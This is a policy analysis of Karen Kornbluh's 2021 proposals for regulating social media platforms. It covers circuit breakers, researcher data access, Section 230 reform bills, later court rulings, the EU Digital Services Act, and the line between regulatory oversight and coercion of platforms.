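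Mitt Romney said newspapers and television also chase audiences and take political sides, and asked why social media should face rules that they do not. Kornbluh, who had worked at the ratings company Nielsen, again compared social media with newspapers and broadcasters, and added that radio had rules against secret payments to disc jockeys. She suggested that platforms label bots and deepfakes and ensure that a blue checkmark said to identify a human actually does. Romney said he totally agreed about the labels.

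Access to platform data has since become harder in some ways. Twitter ended researchers' free access to its data feed in 2023. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that journalists and academics used to track popular posts, in August 2024, and offered a replacement to a narrower group of approved researchers.

### Group recommendations and circuit breakers

Kornbluh asked platforms to stop recommending groups automatically. Facebook had already promised part of this in January 2021, when Zuckerberg said it would permanently stop recommending political and civic groups. That same month, *The Markup*, a news site, found that the company had not kept an earlier, temporary version of the promise. This is a good reason to pair a design rule with outside data. A ban on all group recommendations would be easier to check than a ban on political ones, but it would also make choirs and patients' groups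 harder to find.

Her other design remedy was the circuit breaker, which would temporarily slow fast-spreading material while people review it. Rutgers credits the idea to its law professor Ellen Goodman. In *Social Media Platforms Need to Flatten the Curve of Dangerous Misinformation* (2020), Goodman and Kornbluh borrowed it from the New York Stock Exchange, which halts trading for 15 minutes after a 7 percent fall. They proposed a trigger of 100,000 Facebook interactions within 12 hours, which roughly the top 0.01 percent of posts from public pages reached. If pages published a million posts in that time, reviewers would have about 100 to check. People could still view a paused post, but anyone trying to share it would be warned that it was under review. Reviewers would then remove the post or release it.

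In *Written Testimony* to the House that December, Kornbluh (2021) gave an example of what such a brake might stop, a COVID conspiracy film that got more than 20 million views in 12 hours.

A brake set to act at one million views would have acted after 36 minutes if the film had gained views at a steady rate. Viral posts tend to start slowly, however, and if the views had doubled every hour, it would have taken about 7 hours and 40 minutes. In both cases 95 percent of the views were still to come, so stopping the spread completely and then removing the film would have prevented 19 million views. A real brake would prevent fewer, since people could still watch the film and share screenshots.

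Now suppose a true video's views also double every hour, and the brake holds it at one million views for the two hours reviewers need to clear it. Without the brake it would have reached four million, so three million views are delayed. That hardly matters for a politician's speech, but it could be dangerous for an evacuation warning. WABE's *Can Circuit Breakers Stop Viral Rumors On Facebook, Twitter?* (2020) describes how unfounded rumours that left-wing activists had started the Oregon wildfires of September 2020 went viral during the fires. A brake that reacts only to speed would hold back true warnings along with such rumours.

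Platforms could limit the brake to certain subjects, but then someone has to judge content before the review begins. The Center for American Progress' *Coronavirus Disinformation* (2020) recommended a brake for trending coronavirus posts that showed reliable signs of misinformation. In the Senate, Kornbluh wanted to slow "radicalizing content" while reviewers decided whether it broke the rules or threatened public safety. Calling content "radicalizing" prejudges much of what the reviewers are supposed to find out. The trigger in her article with Goodman avoids this problem because it depends only on the number of interactions. But networked pages had helped to spread the COVID film, and each copy could stay below the limit unless the platform counted the copies together.

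Facebook took a similar measure in October 2020, when it reduced the reach of a *New York Post* story about Hunter Biden's laptop while it waited for fact-checkers. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that the story was not Russian disinformation, that Facebook should not have demoted it, and that the company no longer temporarily demotes material in the United States while waiting for fact-checks. A published rule triggered by how fast a story spreads, with a short deadline, would have been easier to defend, but it would still have delayed the story during an election campaign.

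### What lawmakers did with these ideas

In November 2022 the Senate Homeland Security Committee's Democratic majority staff published a report on domestic terrorism that quotes Kornbluh on "rabbit holes" and mentions her examples from Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. According to AFRO, the staff recommended that companies change their algorithms and products so that they don't encourage extremist content. Kornbluh had made a similar argument, but other witnesses at the same hearing had too, so the recommendation cannot be traced to her alone.

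Two American bills covered parts of her programme. In December 2021, Portman and Coons released a draft of the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a bill on researchers' access to platform data. It closely follows the plan of Persily, who had worked with Portman's staff. Romney was among the sponsors when senators reintroduced it in 2023. The Social Media NUDGE Act, which Amy Klobuchar and Cynthia Lummis introduced in February 2022, would have had scientific bodies study ways to slow harmful amplification without judging content. The FTC would then have decided which of those methods large platforms had to adopt. Both bills lapsed without a vote in the full Senate.

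The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers more than either. The European Commission proposed it in December 2020, before Kornbluh's 2021 appearances, and she referred to the draft in her House statement.

| Kornbluh's request | Platform Accountability and Transparency Act | Social Media NUDGE Act | DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for researchers | Yes, for approved projects | No | Yes, for vetted researchers |
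| Outside audits | No, but public figures on viral posts and ranking | No | Yes, every year |
| No automatic group recommendations | No | Only if the FTC chose this measure | No ban, but platforms must reduce the risks their recommendations create |
| Circuit breakers | No | Only if the FTC chose this measure | Not required, but a platform could use one to reduce a risk |

The strictest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year they must assess how their services, including their recommendation systems, contribute to risks such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. They must also offer a feed not based on profiling the user. Platforms choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors some reason to be lenient. Since October 2025, researchers have been able to apply through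 national regulators for internal data on these risks, so platforms do not decide who gets access. Fines can reach 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

The Commission issued its first fine under the law in December 2025, when it fined X €120 million. It objected to X's advertising archive and to the obstacles researchers faced in getting public data from X. It also found X's blue checkmark deceptive because anyone could buy one without a meaningful identity check. Kornbluh had discussed a very similar complaint with Romney. In October 2025 the Commission had preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok also made it too hard for researchers to get public data.

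Cases about ranking and design have moved more slowly. In February 2026 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay and personalised recommendations broke the law. That case concerns compulsive use, especially by children, and would not settle whether a platform must stop recommending extremist groups.

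## How did she want platforms held responsible?

In her written statement to the House in December 2021, Kornbluh (2021) asked Congress to narrow Section 230(c)(1), which protects platforms from liability for posts they carry, in cases where a platform's own design promotes serious illegal content. She would keep (c)(2), which lets platforms remove harmful posts without fear of lawsuits. She also wanted regulators involved, because she considered one-off lawsuits "a blunt instrument".

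### "Neutral tools" and the four bills

Her complaint about (c)(1) was about court rulings on "neutral tools". In 2008 a federal appeals court ruled that Roommates.com could face a housing discrimination suit because it made users state their sex, sexual orientation and whether they had children, then used their answers to steer them. The court added that a site offering only neutral tools would keep its immunity, and later judges applied that reasoning to recommendation software.

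Committee staff gave an example in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Holding Big Tech Accountable* (2021). A site called Experience Project had a group named "I like Heroin". A member asked the group where he could buy drugs, and the site emailed him when another user replied. He bought heroin laced with fentanyl and died. His mother, Ms. Dyroff, sued the owner and lost in 2019, because the site's software handled heroin like any other topic.

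Some judges were uneasy about this. When victims of Hamas attacks lost a similar case against Facebook, Judge Robert Katzmann asked whether rules from the internet's early days should still govern it, and said that was for legislators to decide. The subcommittee was considering four bills.

| Bill | What it would have done |
|---|---|
| H.R. 2154, Protecting Americans from Dangerous Algorithms Act | Removed (c)(1) immunity where a platform's algorithm amplified content directly relevant to certain civil rights or international terrorism claims |
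| H.R. 3184, Civil Rights Modernization Act | Removed immunity for targeting advertisements in ways that break civil rights laws |
| H.R. 3421, SAFE TECH Act | Removed immunity for paid advertisements and for several kinds of claim, including harassment, civil rights and wrongful death |
| H.R. 5596, Justice Against Malicious Algorithms Act | Removed (c)(1) immunity where a larger platform knowingly or recklessly recommended content that materially contributed to physical or severe emotional injury |

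Kornbluh said the bills "would rightly peel back immunity" and did not choose between them, though they differed widely. The SAFE TECH Act would have let Dyroff bring a wrongful death claim. H.R. 5596 would have helped her only if the site had at least five million monthly users and she could show that it acted knowingly or recklessly. H.R. 2154 and H.R. 3184 would not have helped her.

Kornbluh believed lawsuits would still leave gaps. Sometimes a harm falls on society and no individual has standing, the legal right to sue. Companies also lack guidance about what the law expects of them. She therefore wanted updated FTC rules that would let the agency act against deepfakes and fraudulent advertisements. Congress has since addressed part of the deepfake problem with the Take It Down Act of 2025, which requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated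 ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC enforces the law.

### Lyons, Wood and Frederick

Daniel Lyons (2021), a law professor at Boston College, argued in *Assessing Proposed Reforms to the Twenty-Six Words that Created the Internet* that the algorithm bills would make feeds worse for everybody. H.R. 5596 defined an algorithm to include "any computational process" that ranks or displays information. Lyons thought such vague terms would lead platforms to sort posts less, making it harder for users to find what they wanted. He also expected lawyers to stretch the wording as they had stretched a 1991 law against automatic diallers. Suits under that law rose from 351 in 2010 to 4,638 in 2016.

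The comparison is weaker than it looks because the dialler law is unusually attractive to lawyers. It lets people claim at least $500 for each unlawful call, whereas H.R. 5596 would only have removed a defence. Lyons also worried about start-ups that could not afford litigation, but the bill exempted most of them.

Lyons had better evidence from the 2018 sex trafficking exception. Rob Portman, who had introduced the Senate bill behind it, told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that it was a success. But Lyons cited a legal study that found the exception had chilled speech, endangered sex workers and made it harder for police to find trafficked people. Yet prosecutors had used its new criminal provision only once by March 2021, so platforms seem to have reacted to the threat of liability long before any court imposed it.

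Matthew Wood of Free Press Action, a media advocacy group, argued that removing Section 230 would not let people sue over much of the bigotry and election falsehood that troubled lawmakers, because it is lawful (Wood, 2021). He preferred to treat platforms as distributors. A bookseller is liable for an unlawful book only if he knows about it, and a platform would likewise be liable only if it knew that a post was unlawful and kept spreading it. That would mean revisiting *Zeran v. America Online*, a 1997 ruling that protected AOL even though a man had told it that hoax posts giving his telephone number were bringing him death threats.

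Wood saw promise in the two algorithm bills but thought the SAFE TECH Act was unworkable. The act would have removed immunity where a service "has accepted payment to make the speech available", which could cover everything on a site funded by advertising or subscriptions. Kornbluh praised the bills in general terms and did not address this problem.

Kara Frederick of the conservative Heritage Foundation, who had worked at Facebook, wanted to narrow the half of the law that Kornbluh wanted to keep. Frederick (2021), in *Holding Big Tech Accountable*, proposed striking the words "otherwise objectionable" from (c)(2) and ending immunity for companies that remove posts because of their political views. She warned against expanding government "oversight" to police speech. At the hearing, she called the big technology companies "an enemy of the people", according to The Washington Times (2021).

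Kornbluh had answered this kind of objection five weeks earlier, when she told Senator Portman it was extremely important that government "not be in the business of deciding what is true" and that lawmakers should look at a platform's mechanics instead. That is a reasonable defense of a rule against automatic group recommendations, which would apply to all groups regardless of their views, but it works less well for her brake on "radicalizing" posts.

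Kornbluh and Frederick did agree that platforms should have to honour their own published rules. Frederick suggested treating violations as possible fraud or breach of contract, and Kornbluh based most of her second proposal on the same idea.

### The code of conduct

Kornbluh's code would have worked in four steps, which she set out most fully in the Senate.

1. Platforms adopt a set of commitments. Besides the design changes and audits, she wanted them to avoid linking to sites that consistently permit terrorist activity, so that killers' manifestos would not spread from small sites to large ones.
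2. A regulator oversees the code.
3. If a platform breaks a commitment, the FTC treats the breach as a consumer protection violation.
4. Congress makes Section 230 protection depend on following the code. She acknowledged that this step would need legislation.

If Facebook promised to stop recommending groups automatically and an audit found that it still suggested militias, the FTC could accuse the company of deceiving its users without having to prove that anyone had joined a militia. But the agency usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of this kind. It has to obtain an order first, and can seek fines if the company breaks that order. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy order.

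A platform that never signed the code would have no promise to break, so the fourth step, which concerned Section 230 immunity, had to give platforms a reason to join. Kornbluh did not say whether a platform that broke the code would lose immunity only for that breach or for everything. If Facebook recommended a lawful militia page, few people would have a claim against it, so losing immunity for that breach alone would be a small penalty. Losing it for everything would expose Facebook to defamation suits over billions of unrelated posts.

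Her description of the code changed twice in little more than three months.

| | Senate, October 2021 | House, December 2021 | *Just Security*, February 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main target | Design that helps radicalisers | Illegal and "egregiously tortious" activity | Design that amplifies illegal content or activity |
| Enforcement | The FTC punishes breaches | Courts may consult the code in negligence cases | The code is voluntary, though regulators may investigate broken terms of service |
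| Section 230 | Could depend on compliance | Would depend on compliance | Not tied to the code |

Kornbluh (2022) gave the last version in *Disinformation, Radicalization, and Algorithmic Amplification*, an article for *Just Security*, a site on national security law. She now called Section 230 reform itself a "blunt instrument", and warned that it might suppress important speech and still fail to address radicalisation. Negligence suits would take years to produce clear guidance, and in the meantime nervous platforms might remove lawful posts or wait for the law to settle before acting.

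Her position had changed, but not reversed. She still accepted targeted reform if Congress paired it with transparency, consumer protection investigations and a code. But she had dropped conditional immunity, the strongest incentive in her plan, and her doubts about lawsuits now closely resembled those of Lyons and Wood. She may have stopped expecting help from Congress, which she said would likely fail to legislate. The FTC and state attorneys general could investigate broken promises under existing law, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency that writes technical standards, could help with a voluntary code.

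### Section 230 in court and in Congress since 2021

Kornbluh also warned in the article that removing immunity would make a platform liable only if some other law forbade what it did. Two Supreme Court cases decided on the same day in May 2023 illustrated this. In *Gonzalez v. Google*, the family of a student killed by ISIS gunmen in Paris argued that Section 230 should not protect YouTube's recommendations. In the companion case, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the justices held unanimously that the platforms had not aided a terrorist attack merely by hosting ISIS material and recommending it with software that treated it like everything else. The Gonzalez claim failed for much the same reason, so the justices sent the case back without interpreting Section 230. The family would probably have lost even if H.R. 2154 had removed the immunity.

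In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that limited platforms' power to remove posts, and sent both cases back for closer analysis. The majority said that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges posts under its own standards, but left open whether the same is true of software that responds only to users' behaviour. Any law that made immunity depend on a government-approved circuit breaker would now face a harder constitutional challenge than Kornbluh could have expected in 2021.

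A federal appeals court in Philadelphia then used that reasoning against a platform. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after TikTok recommended videos of a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves until they faint. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the court reasoned that if a feed is the platform's own expression, it is not information "provided by another", and (c)(1) does not protect it. The ruling gave Kornbluh much of what she wanted from Congress, at least in the three states and one territory that the court covers.

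Other courts have disagreed, in cases closer to Kornbluh's main concern. The daughter of a pastor whom Dylann Roof murdered in a Charleston church in 2015 argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise Roof. A federal appeals court held in February 2025 that Section 230 barred her claims, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case. In July 2025, a New York appeals court ruled for the platforms in suits over the racist shooting at a Buffalo supermarket.

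Plaintiffs have done better by suing over a product's features. In 2021 a court let parents sue Snap over a filter that displayed a user's speed, after teenagers died in a car crash. Their complaint was about the filter, so it did not matter who had written any post. Lawyers for children have since used similar arguments about features that keep people scrolling. Lennett (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Uses Social Media Verdicts to Press the Case for KOSA* that juries in California and New Mexico found Google and Meta liable for harms to children. New Mexico's attorney general sued under the state's consumer protection law, the kind of case Kornbluh recommended in *Just Security*. These verdicts concern children's safety, and it would be much harder to show that a design feature caused a political murder.

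Congress has done less. By May 2024, nearly 25 bills to amend Section 230 had failed over two Congresses, according to Tech Policy Press' *House Hearing on Proposal to Sunset Section 230*. In November 2025, Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly introduced the Algorithm Accountability Act, which would let people sue large platforms that fail to take reasonable care to stop their recommendation software from causing death or injury. Of the bills from Kornbluh's hearing, H.R. 5596 is the most similar. Another bipartisan proposal would end Section 230 after two years to force a negotiation. A resolution before the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee in 2026 urged Congress to adopt that proposal. Neither it nor the Algorithm Accountability Act appears to have passed.

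At a Senate hearing in March 2026, members of both parties criticised the immunity but mostly didn't call for full repeal, according to Roll Call's *Online liability shield still a lightning rod after 30 years* (2026). IAPP's *Section 230 at 30* describes a proposal by Nadine Farid Johnson of the Knight First Amendment Institute to let platforms keep the immunity only if they met standards on transparency, privacy and interoperability (allowing users to communicate across rival services). Her plan revives the conditional immunity that Kornbluh had dropped, but its conditions wouldn't require anybody to decide which posts are radicalising.

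### When does oversight become coercion?

In her Senate statement, Kornbluh (2021) wrote that "watchful oversight and enforcement" by Congress or the FTC could make platforms behave better even where regulators have no explicit power to act, or where the First Amendment bars them from giving companies orders. This is questionable because, taken literally, it recommends that officials use pressure to get what the Constitution forbids them to order. She may have meant only holding public hearings and enforcing companies' promises, which are usually lawful.

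In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may criticise and persuade, but may not threaten a company to suppress somebody else's speech. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had offered the insurer Lloyd's leniency on unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. By the Court's test, a senator may scold Facebook at a hearing, but an FTC official who hints that an investigation will end if Facebook slows the spread of lawful militia posts is doing roughly what the NRA accused Vullo of.

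A month later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Court could have ruled directly on government pressure on platforms. Two states and several social media users claimed that Biden administration officials had bullied companies into removing posts about COVID-19 and elections, partly by talking about changes to Section 230. The Court ruled 6–3 that they lacked standing because they had not tied particular removals to particular officials, and some platforms had begun restricting such posts before the alleged pressure.

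The Trump administration settled the case in March 2026. The settlement bars the surgeon general, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a federal cybersecurity agency from threatening five platforms into censoring protected speech. It lasts ten years and covers only the plaintiffs, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Biden-Era Social Media Censorship Lawsuit Ends* (2026). The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Settles Lawsuits* (2026) stresses that a district court had found that officials had probably caused platforms to remove some of the plaintiffs. But DiResta's *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish* (2026) points out that the settlement contains no judicial finding or admission that a "censorship regime" existed. The settlement is poor evidence for either side because the new administration had little reason to defend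 the old one.

A change of government exposed another weakness in Kornbluh's plan. In February 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into "censorship" by technology platforms and asked people to report being banned or demoted for their views. It also asked what the platforms had told users about their rules and how they had applied them. Kornbluh had proposed the same test to get platforms to remove more extremist material, but the new FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wanted them to remove conservative speech less often.

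The FTC also demanded documents from Media Matters, a liberal watchdog that had reported on advertisements appearing beside pro-Nazi posts on X. A federal judge blocked the demand in August 2025, finding that it was probably retaliation. When the agency approved a merger of two advertising groups that year, it attached conditions that, according to a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee, favoured certain kinds of content.

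Even the broadcasting rules Kornbluh admired have proved easy to misuse. Brendan Carr, the chairman of the FCC, has defended his pressure on broadcasters as enforcement of their duty to serve the public interest, and says his Democratic predecessors wrote the policies. In a statement to senators, the First Amendment lawyer Robert Corn-Revere (2025) rejected that defence, arguing that neither the Communications Act nor the First Amendment permits such pressure. A code of conduct for platforms would need firmer limits on the regulator than Kornbluh proposed, such as a ban on using the code to demand the removal or restoration of particular lawful posts.

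### Codes of conduct under the DSA

Kornbluh told the House that her code could be consistent with the draft DSA, and the final law does include codes of conduct. The European Commission encourages companies to draw them up, and platforms decide whether to sign. Independent auditors check whether the largest signatories keep their commitments. A platform that breaks a code does not automatically break the law. However, following a code can help show that a platform has reduced its risks, and refusing to take part without explanation can count against it.

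This is softer than the code she described to Congress in 2021. Platforms operating in Europe do not lose their legal protection by ignoring a code. They can lose it for a particular illegal post if they know about the post and fail to act quickly, which is close to Wood's distributor rule. The EU's disinformation code became a code of conduct under the DSA in July 2025, but X had left it in 2023.

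The Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee argues that such codes are voluntary in name only. In a July 2025 staff report, it accused the EU of using the DSA to censor political speech, including Americans' speech, since platforms tend to apply one set of rules worldwide. The majority can point to a letter that Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner responsible for the law, sent to Elon Musk in August 2024. Hours before Musk interviewed Donald Trump on X, Breton reminded him of the platform's duties under the DSA. Breton was clearly using oversight to influence political speech, although the Commission said it had not approved the letter's timing or wording.

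At a hearing in September 2025, Jamie Raskin, the committee's senior Democrat, rejected the majority's account and argued that the Trump administration was the graver threat to Americans' freedom of speech. The FTC's treatment of Media Matters supports his argument but is not relevant to the complaint about European codes. The European Commission's first fine is better evidence against that complaint, because the Commission penalized X for a misleading checkmark and poor transparency and did not require the company to remove any post.
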